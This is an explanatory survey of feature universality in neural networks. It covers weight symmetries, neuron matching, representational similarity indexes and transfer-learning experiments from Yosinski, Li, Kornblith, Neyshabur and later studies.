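# Feature universality across neural networks: analogous features, representational similarity and the studies that defined them

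## Three ways in which two networks can be said to have learned the same thing

Feature universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn to detect the same properties of their inputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones, such as the right label for each photograph. Nobody specifies the intermediate computations, and many different settings of the weights would produce suitable outputs. Yet researchers who examine trained networks, especially image classifiers, repeatedly find intermediate quantities they already know from other networks.

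The more that different networks learn the same things, the more we can learn about all of them by studying one. In this literature, "the same" has at least three meanings. It can mean that one feature in one network corresponds to one feature in another, that two whole layers arrange a set of inputs in similar ways, or that certain features appear in networks generally. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others, and the studies from 2014 to 2020 that shaped the subject did not all test the same one.

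### Layers, neurons and features

Most networks consist of layers of neurons. For a given input, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. It multiplies the preceding layer's activations by its incoming weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the image studies discussed here, a neuron applies the same small block of weights, a filter, at every position of the image. In such networks, "neuron" means the whole channel that one filter produces.

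*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on interpreting the inner workings of image networks, defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number that the network computes from each input. A single neuron can carry a feature, and so can a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another.

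Allowing features to be directions, not just single neurons, matters because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual quality, and found that the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and separately to shiny car fronts. Someone who compares only individual neurons will not find a clean "cat face" feature there, though some combination of neurons in the same layer may still represent one.

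To compare layers, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through a network and record each layer's activations in a matrix. Each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs, and each row holds the whole layer's response to one input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this matrix the representation in their survey of the methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Much of what follows depends on whether a study compares columns or how the rows lie relative to each other.

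### Why the weights cannot be compared one by one

The obvious test would be to lay the weights of two trained networks side by side. It fails for a reason that has nothing to do with what the networks have learned. Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₕσ(wₕ·x + bₕ)

Here wⱼ stands for the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ for its bias, aⱼ for its outgoing weights and σ for the nonlinear function. Because the output is a sum over neurons, swapping two neurons along with their weights and biases changes the list of weights but not the function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). It applies to any pair of adjacent layers in a deeper network.

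Comparing two networks weight by weight can be misleading, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose one network computes 2·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x), with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1 and its outgoing weights are 5 and 2. The two networks agree on every input but differ in every weight. Averaging them entry by entry gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) remarked in *Convergent Learning* that periodically averaging the parameters of networks trained in parallel is not an effective strategy, and that working out which neurons correspond might help.

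A layer with h channels can be ordered in h factorial ways. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues compared has 96 channels, so it has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible orders. Random initial weights make all of them equally likely, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same one.

Other changes besides reordering neurons also leave a network's function the same. In a ReLU network, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. In a tanh network, one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues list many such symmetries. A weight's position and size therefore mean nothing across networks until someone has matched the neurons, which requires looking at their activations.

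### The first layer, where the problem hardly arises

Comparing weights by eye works well in one place, the first layer of networks trained on images, and the whole subject grew out of it. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) opens with the observation that these networks all tend to learn two types of first-layer features, Gabor filters and colour blobs. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its rim, and it responds to edges of one orientation. These filters appear with different datasets and with very different training objectives, such as classifying labelled images, modelling the probability density of unlabelled ones and learning sparse codes. According to Yosinski and colleagues, they are so common that if a network trained on natural images learns anything else in its first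 layer, people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. The observation has since entered textbooks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) states it a little more cautiously, saying that first-layer filters "often" converge to oriented edge and blob detectors, regardless of the training task.

The first layer is easy to compare across networks because its weights attach to pixels, and a pixel means the same thing in every network. Each filter can be printed as a small colour picture, and reordering the neurons only reorders the pictures. Second-layer weights cannot be printed this way because they attach to first-layer neurons, whose order is arbitrary. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) also contrasts the first layer, which can be visualised directly, with deeper filters, whose properties had not yet come out clearly. The study trained VGG-11, a network with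 eight convolutional layers, with filters enlarged to 7 by 7 positions. On inspection, the spatial patterns were rather smooth and redundant at every layer. These patterns show the shape of the filters, but a convolutional layer also mixes the channels of the layer below, and a filter's shape does not show what those channels respond to.

Even in the first layer, saying that two networks learn "the same features" means that they learn the same kinds of feature. Both can have a bank of edge filters without the 30-degree filter in one having an exact match in the other. In deeper layers, nobody can list the kinds in advance, so even this looser resemblance is hard to state and has to be defined by what the neurons do on the same inputs.

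### Analogous features

Two features in different networks are analogous if they respond to the same property of the input. This relation is between individual features and doesn't depend on what the rest of either network looks like.

The usual evidence is the correlation between the activations of a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other when both networks receive the same inputs. It is the average product of the two activations' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues computed it over the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of the activations, which is sensible because a network can rescale its neurons without changing its output.

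Correlation between two features is evidence that they are analogous, but it doesn't prove it. If skis and snow always appear together in a set of photographs, a ski detector and a snow detector will correlate strongly, but adding pictures of skis in a shop would weaken the correlation. A low correlation can also mislead, because a neuron's counterpart in another network may be a direction spread over several neurons. Li and colleagues allowed for this by including in "convergent learning" both features that are "individually similar" between networks and groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces.

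### Representational similarity

Representational similarity is a relation between two layers on a chosen set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) frames the problem as finding a function s(X, Y) that gives one number for how similar the layers' activations are. X contains the activations of p₁ neurons on n examples, and Y contains the activations of p₂ neurons on the same n examples, with the mean subtracted from each column. The layers may have different widths, and individual neurons don't have to be matched between them.

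Comparing two representations requires deciding which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalise this by calling two representations equivalent if some permitted transformation turns one into the other. Reordering the columns is nearly always permitted, because neurons have no natural order. Permitting rotation ignores more differences, but rotation, like reordering, preserves all distances and angles between the inputs' rows. An arbitrary invertible linear map generally preserves neither. Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring reordering and rotation, but not arbitrary invertible linear maps. No choice suits every case. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have assigned meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where even permitting rotation makes no sense.

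A similarity score depends as much on the inputs as on the function, because it compares two layers only on those n examples. Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks' outputs may agree because the inputs are easy, and that this agreement may not hold on unfamiliar inputs. There is no obvious reason why the same problem would not affect inner layers.

Representational similarity is an attractive notion because it applies even when individual units cannot be matched. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of a macaque and a human looking at the same images. Electrodes measure the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region of the visual system, and functional MRI measures the human's. These signals are different kinds of quantity, so they cannot be paired directly. But researchers can compute how much each brain's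 responses differ between every two images, then compare the two tables of differences. The paper lists half a dozen names for this sort of agreement, including "latent space alignment" and "model alignment". Muttenthaler and colleagues ask researchers to state the data, the systems, the measurements, any further processing of those measurements, and the function that produces the score for any such comparison.

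### Universality, and the separate matter of reuse

Universality is a claim about a population of networks. Olah and colleagues call a feature universal if it reliably forms across different models and tasks, and they extend the claim to the connections between features. A single pair of networks can only provide an example of universality or a counterexample to a strict version of the claim.

A claim that networks reliably learn the same features is incomplete unless it specifies what varies between them. The networks in *Convergent Learning* share architecture and data but differ in their seed, the random starting point of training. If their features matched perfectly, that would show that the seed makes no difference, but not whether another architecture learns the same features. The observation that first layers learn similar features was made across different datasets and training objectives,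 but all with natural images. One can also vary the task, or even compare networks with animals. The claim should specify the share of training runs in which the features appear, and whether it covers some features or most, since claiming that some features recur everywhere is far weaker than claiming that most do.

People often confuse these three senses with a fourth notion, whether features learned for one task are useful for another. The confusion goes back to Yosinski and colleagues, who use "general" in two ways. They begin by calling first-layer features general because they appear regardless of the dataset and objective, which is a claim about recurrence. About a page later, they define generality as the extent to which features learned on task A can be used for task B, which is what they measure. They note that this depends on how similar A and B are.

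Recurrence and reuse may well occur together, but neither implies the other. A feature learned on task A can be useful for task B even if a network trained on B from the start would solve it without ever learning that feature.

### Where the notions come apart

Two small constructions, which need nothing beyond correlations, show how far analogous features and representational similarity can diverge.

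Pair 1 starts from a layer with two uncorrelated neurons, x and y, each with variance 1. The second layer is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons are u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. The rotation loses no information, since x = (u − v)/√2 and y = (u + v)/√2. Any two inputs are the same distance apart in both layers, and a following layer could undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. By any standard that disregards rotation, the two representations are identical. Yet every correlation between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other has an absolute value of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a search for pairs that correlate above 0.9 would find none. The correlations can be even lower in wider layers. With 64 neurons, a suitable rotation reduces all of them to 0.125 in absolute value.

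If x responds to cat faces and y to car fronts, then u is a polysemantic neuron much like the one in InceptionV1. The second layer still contains the cat-face feature, as the direction (u − v)/√2. Pair 1 therefore has no closely matching neurons but a perfect match for every direction, so whether it contains analogous features depends on whether features must be single neurons or can be any direction. There is some reason to favour neurons, since ReLU acts on each one separately. The symmetries that Zhao and colleagues give for ReLU networks are reorderings and rescalings, whereas purely linear networks allow any invertible map, including rotations. Training could therefore favour some axes over others. Li and colleagues explicitly ask whether separately trained networks differ by something like a rotation, which is an empirical question.

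Pair 2 is the opposite case, in which two layers share a feature but arrange the inputs differently. One layer has the neurons s and 3a, the other s and 3b, where s, a and b are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The neuron s has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, and every other correlation between the layers is zero. But s accounts for only one tenth of each layer's variance. The squared distance between two inputs is the squared difference in s plus nine times the squared difference in a (or in b), so on average 90 per cent of it comes from something the other network does not compute. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between examples depend mainly on the directions of large variance. Two networks can therefore share a feature exactly even though it has little effect on how either arranges the inputs, and similarity indexes give such pairs widely different scores.

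We cannot tell from the activations whether the large unshared neuron is important. If the outgoing weights of 3a and 3b are zero and those of s are equal, the two networks produce the same outputs on every input, even though most of the variance in their layers is not shared.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analyze this effect in networks with one hidden layer. They study the matrix of similarities between inputs, which is a sum with one term per neuron, so even a neuron with no influence on the output contributes to it. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and obtained six distinct solutions in two families that compute different functions. By adding neurons that don't change the function, they produced networks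 that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also produced networks with different functions and highly correlated matrices.

These are deliberate constructions in very small networks. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the parameters with the smallest norm restores a unique geometry in which features are weighted by their contribution to the function. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, so the geometry of trained networks may well be less arbitrary than the worst case. Still, a similarity score alone cannot establish whether two networks compute the same thing.

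In Pair 2, how well each layer can be reused depends on the new task. Both layers work equally well if the task's labels depend only on s, but only the first is useful if the labels depend on a.

Universality can fail even when every pair of networks shares a feature. Suppose p, q and r are uncorrelated features, and three networks carry p and q, q and r, and r and p respectively. Any two of the networks share one feature perfectly, but no feature occurs in all three. An average over pairs would not show this.

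Researchers have gathered six main kinds of evidence, and most of them bear directly on one notion only.

| Kind of evidence | What the researchers do | Notion it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, as in Yosinski and colleagues | Copy the lower layers of a network and train new upper layers on another task | Reusability |
| Neuron matching, as in Li and colleagues | Correlate neurons across networks that differ in seed and pair them off | Analogous features, mainly in single neurons |
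| Similarity indexes, as in Kornblith and colleagues | Compute one score for two layers on the same inputs | Representational similarity |
| Stitching | Join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer | Representational similarity, judged by use instead of geometry |
| Inspection of features, as in Olah and colleagues | Establish what a neuron responds to, then look for it in other networks | Analogous features |
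| Surveys of many networks | Repeat a comparison while varying seed, architecture, data or task | Universality, over whatever varied |

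## Transfer experiments: can a new network use another's features?

The first layer of an image network looks general, but the last layer has to be specific because each of its neurons stands for one class in the training set. A "tabby cat" neuron, for example, doesn't help classify vehicles. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find out where in between the features change from general to specific, and whether they change at one layer or gradually over several.

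Nobody can interpret deeper filters by viewing them as pictures, so "How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) tested whether another network could use them. The study took layers from a network trained on task A, trained a new network for task B on top of them, and measured how much accuracy the new network lost compared with one trained only on B. The paper defines features as specific to A to the extent that a network for B cannot use them.

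### Two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network of the AlexNet design on each set and called the two networks baseA and baseB. Then they picked a number n from 1 to 7, copied the first n layers of a base network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the result on B. For example, A3B has three layers copied from baseA and five new ones trained on B. A plus sign after the name means that the copied layers were also trained on B. Otherwise they stayed frozen.

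| Network | Source of the copied layers | Copied layers during training on B | What the network isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnB | baseB | Frozen | The cost of splitting a network, with no change of task |
| AnB | baseA | Frozen | The cost of splitting plus any cost of using A's features |
| BnB+ | baseB | Keep learning | The effect of training for longer |
| AnB+ | baseA | Keep learning | Any lasting benefit of having seen A |

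In BnB, new upper layers are trained on top of frozen layers copied from baseB. BaseB's original upper layers reached its full accuracy with those same features, so if the new ones fall short, the cause is the training and not the features. Without BnB, every loss of accuracy in AnB would have looked like evidence that A's features don't suit B.

### Where accuracy fell, and why

The base networks ranked the correct class first for 62.5 per cent of validation images. BnB matched this when the researchers kept one or two layers. It did worse with three to six, and worst with four or five, even though the frozen features were the same ones baseB had used. With six or seven layers kept, accuracy was nearly back to the base level.

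Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to fragile co-adaptation. During joint training, neurons in neighbouring layers had come to depend on one another in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. Performance recovers near the top of the network, either because one or two layers are easy to relearn or, as they point out, because the last layers may be less co-adapted. BnB+ showed no such drop, so training the copied layers too was enough to prevent it.

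In AnB, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Yosinski and colleagues took this as evidence that second-layer features are general as well, at least for these two tasks, which nobody could have established by looking at them. Keeping three layers cost a little accuracy, and keeping four to seven cost more. The control splits the loss into two parts:

base − AnB = (base − BnB) + (BnB − AnB)

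The first bracket is the loss from broken co-adaptation, and the second is the loss from features specific to A. Broken co-adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5, and specificity for most of it at layers 6 and 7. So the poor performance of the middle layers is mostly not evidence that their features are specific to task A. The subtraction assumes that new upper layers are equally hard to train on A's features and on B's own. That is plausible for two random halves of one dataset, but the experiment doesn't test it.

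The AnB+ result surprised the researchers most. Networks that started with A's layers and then fine-tuned everything on B beat networks trained on B alone, by 1.6 per cent on average over all choices of n and by 2.1 per cent when at least five layers came from A. People already used transfer to avoid overfitting on small datasets, but this dataset was large, with 645,000 images. Longer training does not explain the gain, because AnB+ also beat BnB+, which trained for just as long, by 1.4 per cent on average.

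### Distant tasks and random filters

Two random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks. The dataset has 13 classes from the cat family, and a random split puts about six or seven on each side, so cat features at every level are useful in both networks. To get tasks as different as ImageNet allows, Yosinski and colleagues also split it into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural ones. They sorted most classes using ImageNet's category hierarchy and placed the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and strawberries with the natural ones.

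Transfer reduced accuracy more for the man-made/natural split than for the random split, and the gap widened with depth. With all seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell 8 per cent below the base networks for the random split and 25 per cent below for the man-made/natural split. The same layer of the same design can therefore appear fairly general or very specific, depending on which task B the researchers choose.

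Even features from the distant task did better than random ones. When the frozen layers had random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third onwards. This contradicted a 2009 study in which Jarrett and colleagues found random filters almost as good as learned ones in networks of two or three layers on a much smaller dataset. Yosinski and colleagues caution that their network with three random layers failed to converge, and that different settings might have made it do so. They also note that the two studies differed in nonlinearity and layer sizes, among other things.

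Each point also comes from only a few runs. One network took about nine and a half days to train on a graphics processor, and the researchers tested four random splits of a single architecture. Because they had so few runs, they averaged the fine-tuning gains over several layers. The broad pattern (good transfer in the bottom layers, trouble in the middle, specificity at the top) is based on many networks together, but the exact layer at which one cause overtakes the other was found for AlexNet on ImageNet and may not hold elsewhere.

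### Enough for B is not the same as what B would learn

Even near-perfect transfer shows only that A's features are sufficient for B, given some number of trainable layers above them. It does not show whether baseB contains those features, and Yosinski and colleagues never compared the inner activations of baseA and baseB.

A low layer passes the transfer test if it keeps the information that B needs in a form later layers can use, and many different sets of features could do that. For example, a frozen first layer that passed the image on unchanged would have none of baseB's edge detectors, yet the seven layers above it could probably still learn the task quite well. The random filters show that many possible layers fail the test, but a layer can do better than random filters without having the same features as baseB.

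Poor transfer is also weak evidence that two networks' features differ. B4B and B5B lost accuracy even though they used features identical to baseB's, so a drop in A4B's accuracy does little to show whether baseA and baseB have analogous features at layer 4.

Some researchers have explicitly inferred convergence from reuse. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, argue that if a representation leads to good performance on a variety of tasks, networks trained well on any of those tasks will learn similar representations. They define a layer as general when networks trained on different tasks consistently learn similar versions of it. The inference also requires that training reliably find the widely useful representation rather than another that suffices for the single task.

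### A case where reuse and convergence agree

Magill and colleagues also checked their argument by making both measurements on the same networks. These networks had four hidden layers and learned to solve Poisson's equation on a square. In physical terms, each network took a position (x, y) and output the electric potential there, given a small patch of charge inside a box with grounded walls. Moving the charge sideways changes the task by a controlled amount, which is much harder to do with photographs.

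The researchers followed Yosinski's protocol to test reuse. Donor networks learned the problem with the charge in the centre, and recipients had to solve it with the charge at 0.6, with the wall at 1. They divided the error of the frozen transfer networks by the error of the frozen controls, so a perfectly general layer scores 1. Layers 1 and 2 scored about 5, which the researchers count as general within the spread of their runs. Layer 3's score fell from about 64 in networks with eight neurons per layer to 18 in networks with sixteen. Layer 4 scored about 100,000.

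To test convergence, they trained networks from four seeds at each position of the charge and compared them with SVCCA, an index that finds the most correlated pairs of directions in two layers. They summed the correlations to estimate how many dimensions two layers share. They then measured how much lower this number was for networks that solved different problems than for networks that solved the same problem from different seeds. The comparison is sensible because it removes the differences that the seed alone produces. It also means that a layer can count as general even if separate runs agree only partly. In networks 20 neurons wide, layers 3 and 4 differed between seeds in about 15 per cent of their components even when the task was the same.

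The two methods ranked the layers the same way. Layers 1 and 2 were general, layer 4 was specific, and layer 3 became more general as width increased. Layer 3's SVCCA score improved from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent as its transfer score improved. The researchers could also see what the networks had in common in the first layer. It had about nine dimensions. Two carried the original coordinates, rotated, and the rest together picked out the corners, walls and centre of the square. Every position of the charge produced a mixture of these.

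This is decent evidence that reuse and convergence can go together. But the tasks are closely related, since they all use the same equation on the same square and only move a charge along a line. The geometry of the square matters in every task, so it's not surprising that every network learned it. The transfer check also covered only widths from 8 to 24. In much wider networks, the SVCCA measure showed layers 2 and 3 becoming more specific again, perhaps because training had stopped too early, and nobody ran the transfer test on those networks.

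Two of Yosinski's findings did not clearly carry over. Magill and colleagues saw possible co-adaptation only in the narrowest networks, and fine-tuning the transferred layers brought no gain. Fine-tuning may not have helped because these networks can be trained on unlimited noise-free points, so a donor network provides no extra data.

### Where a pretrained network and a fresh one part ways

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) report a contrasting result. They took a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four sets of 50,000 images: photographs, clip art, quick doodles and chest X-rays. They also trained the same architecture on each set from random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned network reached 74.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.9 per cent for the one trained from random weights.

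That difference is an argument against equating reuse with convergence. A far better representation for clip art existed, but a network trained only on clip art did not find it. However, a network trained on 50,000 images may not be "well-trained" in the sense Magill and colleagues intended, and might have found that representation with more data. Yosinski's 1.6 per cent gain with 645,000 images is partly consistent with this, since the gap is much smaller but does not disappear.

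Neyshabur and colleagues also compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), an index from Kornblith and colleagues. CKA measures how closely two layers agree on which inputs are similar, and a perfect match scores 1. On the chest X-rays, the first layers of two fine-tuned networks scored 0.67. The score was 0.004 for a fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights, and 0.002 for two networks trained from random weights. They conclude that networks trained from random weights have different features even when their accuracy is high.

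These scores are hard to interpret. Two fresh networks on clip art also scored only 0.003 at the first layer, although first-layer filters in image networks are known to be alike and reordering the neurons doesn't affect CKA. Perhaps the networks learned unusual first layers because they had no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales activations during training), or perhaps the scores understate the resemblance. The fresh networks did behave alike. By the study's counts for clip art, two of them shared about 87 per cent of their mistakes, slightly more than two fine-tuned networks did (84 per cent), though the fresh ones made more mistakes and so had more chance to overlap. Either way, a fresh network scored about as low against a fine-tuned one as against another fresh one, so the scores can't show what difference pretraining made to convergence.

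The resemblance between two fine-tuned networks has a more ordinary cause, which is that both started from the same trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by moving in a straight line from the weights of one network to those of the other, and measuring accuracy along the way:

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1

Accuracy did not fall between two fine-tuned networks, and in places it rose slightly. It dropped sharply between two fresh networks, even when both had started from the same random weights. This drop does not prove that fresh networks have different features, since averaging also fails for networks that have the same neurons in a different order. The lack of a drop between fine-tuned networks is more informative, because it shows that fine-tuning left both networks close enough to their common starting point to be averaged. Liu, Long and colleagues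 (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, likewise found that the weights of transferred networks stay close to the pretrained region when the new dataset is similar. Two networks fine-tuned from one parent are therefore not separately trained, so their agreement is not evidence for universality.

Neyshabur and colleagues agree with Yosinski on the order of the layers. They moved the weights of one part of a network back towards their starting values, added noise, and measured how much disturbance the network could tolerate. It tolerated less in parts nearer the output. This support is indirect, because a layer's sensitivity to noise is not the same as its usefulness on another task.

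### Gains that don't come from features

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of pretraining comes from reused features. They cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them, with blocks as small as single pixels. Shuffling single pixels destroys the eyes and edges that feature detectors respond to, but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. For photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reused features. For doodles it did not shrink in this way. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Some of the benefit, especially in speed, must therefore come from something other than visual features.

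In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) gave every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a random label, so that a network could only memorise the answers. They then pretrained a small convolutional network on one set of random labels and measured how long it took to memorise another. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the data), each extra epoch of pretraining saved about one epoch on the second set. Pretraining on images of random pixels, which contain nothing to learn, also helped, and for a while it helped more than the same amount of training on the real task.

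Part of the explanation is the size of the weights. The last layer's weights had grown about 24-fold during pretraining on random labels, and when Yu and Guth scaled them back to their original size, that layer's contribution vanished. The convolutional layers' contribution survived rescaling, and Yu and Guth traced some of it to the covariance of the weights. They studied one architecture and measured only training speed, so their results do not show that pretraining on noise improves accuracy on new images.

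This affects Yosinski's result less than one might fear. BnB+ also starts from trained layers, with whatever weight scale and pixel statistics ImageNet training leaves behind, yet it did not improve on the base networks, while AnB+ did. The two differ in that AnB+ had also been trained on another 645,000 images, so the gain probably comes from something learned about those images. Studies that compare a pretrained network only with one trained from scratch lack this control.

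A large gain from transfer can depend very little on what the network learned before, and how much it depends on this seems to vary by architecture. In *Architecture Shapes Transfer Specificity in Implicit Neural Representations*, Eng (2026) studied networks that take a coordinate and output the value of a curve or a physical field at that point. He pretrained them on one curve, fine-tuned them on a related one, and divided the final error of a fresh network by that of the pretrained network. The ratio was 23 for SIREN, a design built on sine functions, and 10.7 for a plain ReLU network. With pairs of unrelated random curves, the ratio was still 14 for SIREN, but it fell to 0.41 for the ReLU network, which means the pretrained network did worse than a fresh one.

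CKA between networks from different seeds did not reliably separate the two kinds of gain either. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the fresh networks were trained at ten times the learning rate of the fine-tuned ones. That difference is less likely to explain the contrast between the designs, since they shared this protocol.

### The same question in transformers

Most recent work on reusing features from different layers concerns transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer passes its input through a stack of similar blocks. Researchers study these networks with linear probes. They freeze the whole network, record the activations at one point, and train only a linear classifier on them. They rarely copy the lower blocks and retrain the rest.

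Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, scored every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average improvements from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often around the middle. They suggest that the final layer can become too specialised to the pretraining objective, such as predicting the next word. This agrees with Yosinski and colleagues' findings at layers 6 and 7.

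Lower layers give different results under copying and linear probing. In Yosinski's experiment, copying only the first layer does not reduce accuracy, because seven trainable layers follow it. A linear probe on that layer would do badly, since a linear classifier cannot build a dog detector out of edges. Copying results suffer only if a layer has lost information or become specialised, whereas probing results also suffer if the layer has not yet computed the features the task needs. The same network can therefore produce a probing curve that peaks in the middle and a copying curve that declines steadily.

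The findings for vision models are less settled. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, note that Skean and colleagues found the final layer still best in some common vision transformers, while other groups found better features in earlier layers. Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. In the vision models, the best place to read features was most often in the final block, but usually inside it rather than at its output. Activations in the middle of the block's feedforward part (two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them) gave the best results in 65 per cent of 270 pairings of model and dataset. The output that researchers normally use belonged to a type that was best in only 6 per cent. Which layer transfers best is therefore a less well-defined question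 for a transformer than it was for AlexNet.

Their results on distance fit the older finding well. When they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best depth to probe moved towards the input as the corruption got worse. Across 18 datasets, the gain from choosing the best place to probe was also larger for harder datasets (a rank correlation of 0.87). Some of that correlation must come from headroom, because a model that already scores 99.6 per cent on a flower dataset can gain almost nothing. The corruption result is stronger evidence because it concerns where the best features are and not just how much better they are.

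*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), a study of which layers to combine for a new task, reports that its method chose mostly late layers for vision models pretrained only on variants of ImageNet. It suggests that models trained on larger and more diverse data spread useful information more evenly over their depth. If that is right, where features become specific depends on the source data as well as the target task. Yosinski and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because both their source and target tasks came from ImageNet.

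*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) also reports co-adaptation. It compares two versions of a language model, one trained to fill in masked words and one whose training included a period of next-word prediction. Putting the second version's lower layers into the first produced worse representations than those of either original. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the new lower layers and the middle and deep layers, which had co-adapted with the old ones. Unlike the upper layers in Yosinski's experiments, these layers were not retrained after the swap, which makes the test closer to stitching.

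## Matching single neurons between separately trained networks

Transfer experiments cannot show whether two networks contain the same features, so Li and colleagues compared the neurons directly. They trained four AlexNet networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, and asked whether they could reorder the neurons of one network to line up with those of another. The networks ranked the correct class first for 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images. They were almost equally accurate, but they could have been using quite different features.

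### Two ways of pairing neurons

Li and colleagues correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another. In convolutional layers, they computed each correlation over positions in the image as well as over the validation images. The first layer, conv1, gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations.

There are two ways to read pairs off such a table. Semi-matching gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated neuron in the second, and several neurons may end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. The two can disagree even in a table with three invented neurons per network:

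| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for an average correlation of 0.90. The best of the six possible one-to-one matchings pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.20 and an average of 0.73. It separates A1 and B1, the most correlated pair in the table, because keeping them together would leave A2 with B2 and lower the total to 2.10. As a result, A1 has a correlation of only 0.45 with its assigned partner, even though B1 is nearly a copy of it.

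In the real networks, the two methods agreed for most neurons. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

The best pairs in conv1 had correlations close to 1, and the worst about 0.3. Li and colleagues measured the share of neurons in the first network that had no match in the second with a correlation above 0.5. It was 17 per cent in conv1, 37 per cent in conv2, 63 per cent in conv3, 92 per cent in conv4 and 75 per cent in conv5. Most first-layer neurons therefore have a recognisable counterpart, but hardly any in the fourth layer do, even though the threshold is lenient. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter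 of their variance, since the shared fraction is the square of the correlation.

Correlation only detects straight-line relationships, so a neuron could depend on another in a curved way and still seem unrelated. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much the value of one neuron reveals about the value of another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

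The sum runs over all pairs of values a and b, and it is zero when the neurons are independent. They estimated the probabilities from 60,000 sampled activations, sorted into bins that each held 5 per cent of the values, plus an extra bin for activations at or near zero. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. This is reassuring about the measure, but the pairs they show come from conv1 and conv2, and the missing matches are mostly in higher layers.

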